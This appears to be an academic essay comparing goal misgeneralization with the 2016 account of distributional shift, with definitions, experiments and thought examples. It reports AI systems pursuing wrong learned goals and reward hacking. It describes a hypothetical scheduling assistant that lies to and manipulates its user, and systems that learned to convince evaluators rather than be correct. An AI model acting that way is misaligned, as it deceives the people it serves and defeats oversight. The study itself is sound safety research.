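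Most of the methods Amodei and colleagues selected deal with predicting a right answer *y* from an input *x*. A model that does this has beliefs about *y*, in a loose sense, but nothing in the mathematics represents a goal that could differ from the designers' own. By adopting this set-up, they also adopted its account of failure as mistaken belief. This explains their section on distributional shift well, but it is a weaker explanation of how the paper sorts problems by cause, because that sorting covers agents as well as predictors.

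They also wanted problems that were ready for experiments and did not depend on extreme scenarios. Amodei wanted researchers to stick for now to the kinds of system that already existed, although he had read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about AI smarter than humans, and found their work thought-provoking. He valued what he called the empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher suspects a problem, tests for it, finds that only part of it is real and tries again.

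The paper's audience was also a consideration. Baum (2016), who had asked Amodei the questions in Conn's interview, wrote that October that many people in AI had received the focus on superintelligence poorly. He quoted the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, who called it a distraction from the real problems of existing AI. Amodei was pleased that Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had praised the paper. Amodei thought much of the doubt among such critics came from vagueness about how anyone could work on the problem.

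An overconfident speech recognizer suits this programme well because researchers can compare its confidence with its errors. In 2016 it would have been harder to say what to measure to find out whether an agent had learned the wrong goal. But the wish for concrete problems can't be the whole explanation. Side effects and reward hacking are also about goals, and Amodei said that many of the long-term worries were instances of these two problems. He and his coauthors easily turned both into proposals for experiments.

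Some people with more speculative interests also described shift this way. Taylor and coauthors (2016), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, looked for solutions that would still work for systems much more capable than those of the day. They discussed new cases where the training data do little to determine the right answer. Such gaps can also let a system learn the wrong goal, but Taylor and coauthors asked how to train a system to detect these cases and notify people, which treats the problem as uncertainty about the answer.

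Researchers still see value in detection. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that many safety failures come from misgeneralization under distributional shift, and that nobody can remove the resulting uncertainty by designing or learning a "universally correct" reward function in advance. Yet the first research question in Plaut's agenda is how to detect shift or uncertainty, which researchers have studied widely in image classification but less in agents. An emphasis on recognizing unfamiliar conditions therefore need not come from overlooking misgeneralization.

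### How well agents generalized from 2016 to 2018

Another explanation can be inferred from the state of the field, though Amodei and colleagues did not offer it. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, seems to have produced mostly fragile agents at the time. A wrong goal is easy to notice only when an agent remains competent enough to pursue it. If the agent fails as soon as conditions change, an observer sees a capability failure and has no reason to ask what the agent was trying to do.

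Researchers also rarely tested agents in environments they hadn't trained on. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers commonly trained and evaluated algorithms on a single fixed environment. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) described the same practice in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent tested on its training levels can do well by memorizing them. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that agents that had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed catastrophically on the eleventh.

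To measure the problem, Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A computer generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited. The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on the unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. They then tested all the agents on new levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent with the unlimited supply did best.

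The agents lost competence on new levels even though these came from the same generator as the training levels, so there was no distributional shift. Techniques that reduce such overfitting were standard in other kinds of machine learning, and several helped in CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that researchers in deep reinforcement learning had seldom used them because they bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are identical.

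They also summarized work by other groups from 2018. In one set of experiments, agents were highly capable of memorizing particular computer-generated mazes, and common precautions, such as randomizing the start of each run, often failed to prevent overfitting. In another, researchers changed the difficulty of the levels between training and testing and found that agents regularly overfit to their training distribution.

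Packer and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result, finding that some competence carried over to new conditions, at least in small tasks and after varied training. They used six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and varied properties that affect how the simulated objects move. Two standard algorithms coped fairly well when the test conditions resembled the varied training conditions, and they generalized better than versions with special methods added to improve generalization. Conditions outside the training range were harder.

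These studies date from two years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but agents are unlikely to have generalized better in 2016. The studies help explain why no striking experiment had drawn attention to wrong learned goals. They are less useful for explaining why Amodei and colleagues did not think of such goals anyway, because the paper imagines many systems more capable than those of 2016. Its section on safe exploration even warns that a coherently chosen bad policy may be more insidious than random actions. Amodei and colleagues knew that competence could make bad behaviour worse, but they applied the point to agents that were exploring.

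The generalization studies were not designed to find wrong goals. Packer and colleagues deliberately varied how the environment worked but kept the goal and the reward the same. In CoinRun, which John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, helped create, the character started at the far left of every level and the only coin was at the far right, in both training and testing. An agent that had learned to run to the right end would have scored as well as one that had learned to seek the coin, however many new levels the researchers generated. Telling the two apart required moving the coin, which Langosco and colleagues later did.

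## Goal misgeneralization: definitions and experiments

In CoinRun, an agent that falls into the first pit and an agent that runs flawlessly past the coin both score zero, although anyone watching can see the difference. Because the score doesn't distinguish these failures, researchers who wanted to study the competent one first had to define it. Langosco and colleagues defined it by comparing two ways of explaining an agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues compared what a system does in new conditions with what it could easily do there.

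### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues first define goal misgeneralization informally. Designers train an agent on a reward R, the intended objective, and then some aspect of the environment changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward under R because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′. They call R′, the agent's learned goal, the behavioral objective.

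The word "appears" is the difficulty, because an observer can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour. For example, a delivery robot stuck against a bicycle rack could be described as competently pursuing the goal of touching the rack.

To keep such explanations out, they used a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from two ways of describing a system. A device description gives a rule that turns the system's inputs into outputs, while an agent description names something the system optimizes. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because Newton's laws account for its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A neural network that plays Go well is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat could reasonably be described as either.

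The method then compares how well the two kinds of description predict what the system did. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of the system's actions and of what happened to it. Then

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The upper formula defines the agent mixture. For each candidate reward function R, it multiplies the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ by η_agt(R), the plausibility of R before anyone has observed the system. It then adds up the results. The lower formula defines the device mixture in the same way, using every candidate device d.

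By the formal definition, a policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization when two things are true of it in the off-distribution test environment. Its reward is low, and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces. An observer can then work out which goal the policy is probably pursuing, using Bayes' rule:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

The agent mixture divides its probability among all the candidate goals, so an observer can't make the agent description fit better just by inventing a goal afterwards. Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 400 squares, each equally plausible as its goal, and makes ten moves that are each the single best move towards one particular square. An agent that takes the best move nine times in ten would produce this route with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Dividing by 400 to account for the possible goals leaves about 0.0009. A device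 that picks one of four directions at random would produce the same route with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. The agent description therefore gives the route roughly 900 times the probability that the random description does. If the robot had wandered about for a long time, no square would have explained most of its moves, and the random description would have fit better.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They computed both mixtures for four kinds of route and reported negative log-likelihoods, where a lower number means the mixture explains the route better.

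| Route | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Correct behaviour in new conditions | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column uses equal prior odds for agents and devices, as Orseau and colleagues do. For the misgeneralizing policy, the gap of 15.9 means that the agent mixture made the route about eight million times as probable as the device mixture did. For the capability failure, the devices fit the route slightly better. Their negative log-likelihood of 69 is about what guessing gives, since 50 random choices among four directions give 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. No description explained that route well, and the goal-directed ones did slightly worse than chance.

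The policy that behaves correctly in new conditions also counts as an agent, with the same probability as the policy that heads for the wrong square. The mixtures therefore show only that a policy is goal-directed, and the other half of the definition, low reward, is needed to show that its goal is wrong.

This was an easy test, because Langosco and colleagues constructed the routes to match what they had seen in their experiments, rather than taking them from trained agents. The misgeneralizing route was the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be. The capability failure was a random walk of 50 moves, except that a walker that came upon the old route to the goal would follow it. The test shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but not that it could sort the behaviour of a real network playing a video game. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior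 over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. In their video games they instead judged by watching the agents and proposing a plausible goal.

The result also depends on which devices are considered. In the grid, a device could respond only to the type of square in front of it and the direction of its last move, which makes it hard to write a device that heads for a particular corner. A richer set of devices might have explained the purposeful routes better. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the resulting probability subjective.

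### Two functions that fit the same data

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning system, including those trained without reinforcement learning. They treat training as a search for the parameters θ of a function f_θ that maps inputs to outputs. For an agent, the inputs are its observations so far and the outputs are actions. A scoring function s(f_θ, D_train) rates f_θ on the training data, D_train. Misgeneralization can occur when two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, produce functions that both score well on D_train but differ on the test data, D_test.

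The definition so far covers every kind of failure in new conditions, so two more terms narrow it. A system is capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with training it from scratch. They might use a better prompt or a little more training. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

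They illustrate this with a simple flight-booking assistant. A customer, Alice, rates flights by a weighted sum of cost, number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. Her weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. The assistant searches for weights that explain two of her past choices and happens to find (1, −5, 2), which would belong to someone who likes expensive flights and night flights. The last two rows of the table add a hypothetical new choice.

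| Choice | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice A | cost 7, non-stop, night (booked) | −10 | 9 |
| | cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| | cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Past choice B | cost 8, non-stop, night (booked) | −11 | 10 |
| | cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| | cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| New choice | cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
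| | cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank the flight that Alice booked at the top each time, because it was always the only non-stop flight on offer. When both flights are non-stop, the assistant books the night flight, which costs three times as much. It is capable of doing better in Shah and colleagues' sense, since someone could correct it by changing two numbers. Choosing the flight with the most legroom, however, is beyond its capabilities because it has no feature for legroom.

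Shah and colleagues require capability and the agent-and-device definition does not, so the two can classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose the delivery robot goes to a site where the labels are in an alphabet it has never seen, and it smoothly carries every parcel to the front door. It gets little reward, but its behaviour is plainly goal-directed, so this is goal misgeneralization by the agent-and-device definition. For Shah and colleagues it is a capability failure, unless a little extra training would teach the robot to read the labels. Their classification seems better, since a robot that can't read an address can hardly be said to prefer the door. But it depends on how much tuning counts as quick, and they present their notion of capability as provisional.

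### When a wrong goal can arise

Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough for the agent to acquire robust capabilities rather than memorize sequences of actions, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but not in the test environment. If the agent earned a high reward in training, whatever goal it learned must have correlated with the objective there.

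These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they are easy to meet because almost any real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. So the outcome depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to have the advantage when it relies on simpler features than the objective, or when it is denser, meaning that opportunities to pursue it come up more often.

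Goal misgeneralization can occur even if the proxy doesn't perfectly match the true goal in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* for agents that train on many levels of a game. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy can fall short on the true goal by more than some amount C. In their setup, a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are distinguishing. In all other levels, any policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.

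Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and α is 1 per cent. A policy that optimizes only the proxy loses nothing in 99 per cent of the training levels and at most 1 in each of the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01. If training can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best possible average score, it may stop at this one. If β is 90 per cent and C is 0.5, the policy's average loss in deployment can exceed 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The theorem shows that training could accept such a policy, but it doesn't give the probability that training will find one, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues left inductive biases out of their model.

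### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues built their four main demonstrations from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. Their agents received only the screen's pixels as input. By default, they trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which gave it ample opportunity to become competent. The agents first encountered the changed conditions during testing.

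In CoinRun, the agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. For the test, the researchers moved the coin from its usual place, by the wall at the right-hand end of the level, to a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, jumping obstacles and dodging enemies as competently as before.

An agent that runs from left to right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers also estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agent missed it somewhat less often, which suggests that the coin still influenced it slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random starting points. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. In both experiments, the goal of reaching the end of the level predicted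 the agent's behaviour far better than the goal of collecting the coin. The exact goal is harder to identify, because "move right" and "go to the wall" explain this behaviour equally well. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the two by using a wall that the agent could pass through.

Two other experiments used mazes. In one, a mouse searched for cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. It favoured that part of the maze even when training had varied the cheese's position slightly.

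In the other maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on position to find it. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent could match its training target in colour or in shape but not both. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it took the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

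This result is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than the coin result. The agent was trained with a reward for yellow lines, which does not determine whether a yellow gem or a red line is the better substitute. Langosco and colleagues therefore say that the agent misgeneralized if the designers meant it to collect lines, but the same behaviour would have been a success if they had meant it to collect yellow things.

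It is also doubtful that the agent had learned to value colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the agent received a shrunken picture of the maze, in which lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over ten million episodes. Most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

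The researchers concluded that the agents' apparent preference for yellow came mostly from which colour grid each agent happened to rely on. An agent receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow object appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the green grid can see a yellow gem but can barely see a red line, so it goes to the gem. One that relies on the red grid has the same difficulty with a green line. On plain black backgrounds, about as many agents favoured red lines over green ones as the reverse.

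An agent that can't see the red line isn't rejecting it. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the gem experiment shows a wrong goal only if a little tuning would get the agent to find red lines.

Brown and Young, whose agents also searched mazes for coloured shapes, found the opposite tendency, with shape usually affecting the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect of all. An agent trained on one object and then another kept some of its attraction to the features of the earlier object, even if those features had no part in the later task. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change what the agent pursued. So even a full description of the reward an agent was last trained on may not be enough to predict its learned goal.

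In the remaining Procgen experiment, Keys and Chests, the proxy is a means to the intended goal. An agent collects keys in a maze, uses one key to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward and every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory in a corner of the screen.

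Gathering spare keys mainly wasted the agent's time, but chasing the keys displayed in its inventory made it miss chests, so only the second behavior clearly produces the low reward that the agent-and-device definition requires. The experiment still illustrates why an agent might learn a denser proxy instead of the intended goal. The agent meets keys before it can open any chest, and picking them up was nearly always useful in training.

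Something similar happens in language-model agents, though for a different reason. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached its goal in every run, but that objects resembling goals also influenced its behaviour when they had no use in the task. The paper conjectures that the model had learned associations in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, and that the prompt's instructions did not always override them. The agent had not learned the grid through reward, so the similarity to Keys and Chests is suggestive at most.

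### Monsters, trees and bad company

In the Procgen experiments, the researchers changed the environment. Shah and colleagues wanted cases in which the agent's own success brings about the change.

In the Monster Gridworld, an agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Collecting an apple gives a reward of +1, and colliding with a monster gives −1. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. The sensible policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

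Some agents trained in episodes of 25 steps and others in episodes of 200, and all were then tested for 200 steps. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on short episodes had learned mostly in conditions where shields were valuable. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields afterwards. They gathered more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on long episodes.

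The agents earned points for apples and never for shields, so training contained the information needed to learn the right goal. But always preferring shields did well enough in 25 steps that the reward did not rule it out. Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal somewhere in the middle of a range from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present. A definition in which behaviour is either consistent with a goal or not does not easily describe this result.

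The same difficulty arises in Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns +1 for each tree it chops down. There are at most ten trees, and the fewer are standing, the less likely a new one is to grow. By their formula, the chance is about 9 per cent with one tree left and one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously, with no separate test and no resets. At first it is so bad at chopping that any improvement earns more reward, so its experience is consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". It improves until it has usually cleared the whole board, then goes through a long period of almost no reward before it learns restraint. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization by treating everything the agent has experienced so far as its training data, though one could also describe the agent as not having finished learning.

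Another of their examples involves no reward. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples of simple sums with two unknown quantities. In each example, the computer asks for the unknown values and then gives the answer. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when a sum had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it tended to ask a question first, for example what the value of 6 was. Although the prompt said to give the answer once all the values were known, every example included at least one question, and Gopher's behaviour fitted "ask something, then answer".

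The agent that followed a bad partner around the coloured spheres is the clearest unintended case of goal misgeneralization. Another team had trained it in episodes where the order of the spheres changed each time. The expert bot showing it the order dropped out at random moments, so the agent had to remember the order. The agent received no reward for following the bot, although a side task trained it to predict the bot's position.

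Shah and colleagues removed these dropouts when they swapped the expert for the bad partner, which they call an "anti-expert". Over 100 test runs, the agent scored far below a random policy. It kept following the anti-expert even though its observations included its past rewards, which gave it evidence at every sphere that it was going wrong.

Most of the other cases are artificial. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. The experiments do show that a competent agent trained with a correct reward can still learn a wrong goal.

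### Telling a wrong goal from a wrong reward

One of Shah and colleagues' examples might not be goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human judgements to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Shah and colleagues speculated that the model had learned the goal "give an informative answer" instead of "give an informative answer unless it would do harm", because training had included few harmful questions and both goals had worked equally well.

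But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports in its appendix that the people labelling the training data were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The priorities changed only for the final evaluations. Labellers following the training instructions might well have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal. If so, the fault was in the reward, since the model did what its training rewarded.

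Shah and colleagues asked one of InstructGPT's creators, who guessed that the rewards for such answers had been noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. They concluded that the case remained unclear. To settle it, one would need to know how the training process scored, or would have scored, such answers, and more examples of bad answers would not show that.

According to Langosco and colleagues, a model with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly on that reward, while a model that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly on it. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, for example, earns 0 out of 10. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, describe an experiment in which AI systems scored well because feedback had made them better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, though the answers were correct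 no more often.

A wrong goal is hard to distinguish from a lack of capability, especially in systems that only classify. Shah and colleagues mention a program for spotting skin cancer that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. They suggest that its goal can be read as detecting rulers, but it could equally be described as bad at recognizing cancer. Langosco and colleagues confined their definition to reinforcement learning partly for this reason. In reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. An agent can therefore get one right and the other wrong, while an image classifier has no such division.

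### Too many functions or too few

Whenever training selects a wrong goal under a correct reward, the training data underdetermine the goal. The model family contains the right function, which fits the data, but other functions fit the data too. The section on distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is mainly concerned with the opposite situation, a mis-specified model family that doesn't contain the right function.

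The flight-booking assistant can illustrate both. If Alice cared about legroom as well as cost, stops and night flights, no setting of the three weights would describe her preferences. The assistant could study ten thousand of her bookings and still get some wrong. This is mis-specification, and the remedy is a richer family with a fourth weight. In the actual example, the family included Alice's own weights, which explained both of her choices, but the assistant settled on others that explained them equally well. A fourth weight would only have increased the number of wrong settings that fit.

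So a change that helps with one problem can worsen the other. Amodei and colleagues suggested using large neural networks to reduce mis-specification. The family of functions that such networks can represent may well contain one that is best under both p₀ and p*, but many others that fail under p* can do equally well under p₀.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" recognized that limited data can cause errors, and listed among the unsolved difficulties how to keep track of uncertainty on new distributions when the training data are finite. Ordinary sampling error shrinks as designers gather more data of the same kind, but goal misgeneralization need not. A thousand more bookings in which Alice takes the only non-stop flight, at similar prices, would still fit both sets of weights, while one choice between two non-stop flights could rule out the wrong one. In Monster Gridworld, the agents with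 short episodes trained for at least three billion steps and still collected shields that they no longer needed.

In CoinRun, the same kind of network learns to collect the coin when the coin's position varies in training. This is direct evidence that the model family can represent the intended function, even though some agents run past the coin. For the yellow line, the evidence comes from agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained by an identical procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it sees. The agents were about equally competent at the training task, yet in the test some went for the line and others for the gem. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

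Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goals across several random seeds, so agreement between training runs does not show that the training data ruled out other goals. When several goals fit the data and a network's inductive biases favour one strongly enough, training can arrive at it every time. A designer who retrains the agent as a check will then see it run to the end of the level again.

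## Whether the 2016 examples show wrong beliefs or wrong goals

Most of the examples of distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are imaginary and only a sentence or two long, so no experiment can settle what went wrong in them. But Amodei and colleagues wrote that in this group of accidents, the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs. One can therefore test an example by asking whether the system would still do harm if it had the same goal but everything it believed about its situation were correct.

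If the harm disappears, the system's beliefs were at fault. If it remains, the goal is the most likely cause, though a system with the right goal and true beliefs can still fail because it lacks skill. In the discussion of *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note on how systems fail off-distribution, one commenter gave the example of robots that search for a good sequence of movements. Engineers write the reward for these robots by hand, yet the robots often do badly by that reward in new settings because their search is too weak to find a good plan.

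A system may also try to do what its designers want but be mistaken about what that is. Telling it what they want would correct its behaviour, so by this test it has a false belief, even though the belief is about a goal. A system with a wrong goal could know what its designers want and still do something else.

### Examples that pass as false beliefs

The speech recognizer passes the test because, if it had perfect beliefs about which words the speaker said, it would write down those words. The medical classifier passes for the same reason. Almost any system of this kind would pass, because its output is its belief about the right answer.

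The power-grid agent is a more informative example. An agent that wants a stable grid would not overload it if it learned there was no power shortage. Similarly, the robot whose vision system wrongly rates a route as clear would stop if it knew the route was blocked.

But the power-grid agent passes because of the beliefs that Amodei and colleagues wrote into the example. If supplying more power had always been good for the grid in training, a different agent could have learned the goal of supplying as much as possible. That agent could predict the overload correctly and cause it anyway. An engineer who saw only the blackout could not tell which of the two agents had caused it.

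The language model that produces offensive text while confidently rating it as harmless is also an example of wrong beliefs rather than wrong goals only if we assume it aims to avoid giving offence. Without that aim, it would produce the text even if it rated it correctly.

### The harsh cleaner and the office pets

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not say what the cleaning robot believes when it cleans an office with the harsh materials it used on factory floors, so the mistake could come from wrong beliefs or wrong goals.

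Suppose the robot's reward is the amount of dirt it removes minus the damage it does. On a factory floor, the harsh cleaner removes 10 units of dirt and soap removes 6, and neither does any damage. In the office, the harsh cleaner also does 50 units of damage to the carpet, so using it earns −40, while soap still earns 6. The reward is correct in both places. But a robot trained only in factories never loses points for damage. It could learn the goal of removing dirt without doing damage or just the goal of removing dirt, and either would earn it 10 points on every factory job.

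What the robot uses in the office then depends on both its goal and its beliefs.

| Learned goal | Believes the cleaner is safe on carpet | Knows the cleaner ruins carpet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dirt without damage | Harsh cleaner | Soap |
| Remove dirt | Harsh cleaner | Harsh cleaner |

Three of the four robots ruin the carpet, and their behavior looks the same from the outside. Correcting a robot's beliefs prevents this only if the robot has the right goal. One of the three has both faults, because it wants only to remove dirt and wrongly believes the cleaner is safe. An engineer who found the false belief might reasonably take it for the cause and correct it, but the robot would still ruin the next carpet.

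The robot's designers could tell whether its beliefs or its goal had been wrong by seeing what it does once it knows about the damage. They could let it watch the cleaning product dissolve a scrap of carpet, without any reward or penalty, and then send it back to work. Penalizing it for the damage might change its goal along with its beliefs, and they would not find out which had been wrong.

The example of the robot that washes pets with soap is just as ambiguous. The robot has never seen a pet, so it may mistake a cat for a dirty cushion or not know what soap does to a cat. Or it may have learned the goal of washing anything dirty, because everything dirty in its training was safe to wash. If it shuts the door before fetching the soap, it has predicted that the cat will run away, so it hasn't mistaken the cat for a cushion. But it might still believe that the wash will be good for the cat.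 The designers would have to find out whether it would stop if it knew that the wash was harmful.

Amodei and colleagues probably meant both robots to illustrate false beliefs, since they followed the examples with a warning about agents that misunderstand their situation. But that warning also covers an agent's "heuristic reasoning", which is harder to classify as belief or goal. "Use the strongest cleaner" might be a rule of thumb that the robot would drop if it no longer helped keep rooms clean and undamaged, or it might be the robot's only goal. The examples don't rule out the second possibility.

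### A scheduler that knows what its user prefers

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that would misbehave even if all its beliefs were correct. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, designers train it to arrange the social life of a user called Alice, who usually meets her friends in restaurants. The system may learn the goal of arranging meetings in restaurants instead of wherever Alice prefers. If so, when the pandemic comes, it will still book restaurants even though it knows Alice now prefers video calls.

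In a sample conversation, Alice asks for a video call with a friend. The system replies that she has been missing the curry at a Thai restaurant and would enjoy going there more than a call. Alice says she doesn't want to get sick. The system lies, telling her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and she agrees to go. It uses what it knows about her tastes and worries to get her to the restaurant, so a more accurate picture of Alice would probably make it more persuasive.

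In other respects, the scheduler fits the 2016 description of accidents under distributional shift, since its designers chose a correct objective and conditions changed after training. Shah and colleagues add that training always contains many features that happen not to vary, such as the absence of a major world war or the low price of clean water in developed countries. A learned goal may depend on any of these without anyone noticing until the feature changes.

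The scheduler example shows only that such a failure is coherent, because Shah and colleagues stipulated what the scheduler knows. With the same stipulation, the pet-washing robot would be a clear case of a wrong goal.

### Passages that came close to the later idea

The 2016 paper discusses wrong goals elsewhere, in its sections on rewards, oversight and exploration. Several passages there contain part of the idea of goal misgeneralization.

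One example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concerns Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. Under ordinary circumstances, a cleaning robot's success is proportional to how fast it uses up supplies such as bleach. If the designer therefore rewards the robot for using bleach, it uses more than it needs or simply pours bleach down the drain. As in goal misgeneralization, a proxy is correlated with success at first and later is not. But here the designer chose the proxy, so the reward is wrong, and a robot that pours its bleach down the drain scores very well. The proxy also fails because the robot pursues it so hard, even though the robot stays in the same building. For this to be goal misgeneralization, the designer would have to reward clean rooms, and the robot would have to learn the goal of using bleach anyway.

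The 2016 paper's warning that a coherent bad policy may be worse than random actions also fits wrong goals, but the badly behaved agent in the paper was still learning what its actions did. Amodei and colleagues illustrated sensible exploration with someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Someone who already knew everything about tigers would need neither. Similarly, an agent with perfect beliefs would have no reason to explore and so would not follow the bad policy, whereas an agent with a wrong goal would keep behaving badly even if its beliefs were perfect.

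Amodei and colleagues noted in a footnote that sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's real goals, but they did not ask what would happen if the artificial reward were accurate and a sub-agent still learned to pursue something else. The footnote also does not describe a change of conditions or explain how the conflict arises.

Two proposals in the paper treat an agent's goal as something an observer may have to discover. One is to train agents so that an outsider can easily infer their goals from their actions. The other is the trip wire, a weakness that designers deliberately plant and that an agent could exploit but shouldn't if its "value function is correct". Either might expose a wrong learned goal, but Amodei and colleagues proposed them to address side effects and reward hacking, which they traced to the reward the designers wrote. In the first proposal, the outsider tries to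 infer that same reward.

The section on scalable oversight comes closest to goal misgeneralization. The cleaning robot's real reward is a detailed human evaluation, which it rarely receives. It learns to predict the evaluation from signs that are easier to obtain, first by asking someone whether the room is clean and later by checking for visible dirt. The objective is correct, and the system finds the proxies by itself. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the system has to learn the conditions under which each proxy is valid.

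"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not consider that a proxy might replace the reward as the robot's goal. The paper predicts that the robot would treat visible dirt as evidence about the evaluation, and so would avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because that would break the link between the user's reaction and the real reward. If such a robot trusted a proxy in the wrong conditions, it would be mistaken about its reward, and better information would correct the mistake. A robot that had learned to aim at the absence of visible dirt would sweep the mess under the rug even if it knew how the evaluator would judge this.

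### Whether the CoinRun agent wants the coin

One could object that the difference between a wrong goal and a wrong belief is only a choice of words. The CoinRun agent, which ignores a moved coin and runs to the end of the level, may want the coin and believe the coin is at the right-hand end. The agent that followed a bad partner may have wanted the correct order and believed its partner knew it. Langosco and colleagues themselves describe the problem in terms of recognition when they write in their introduction that an agent trained to pursue a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin" in another position.

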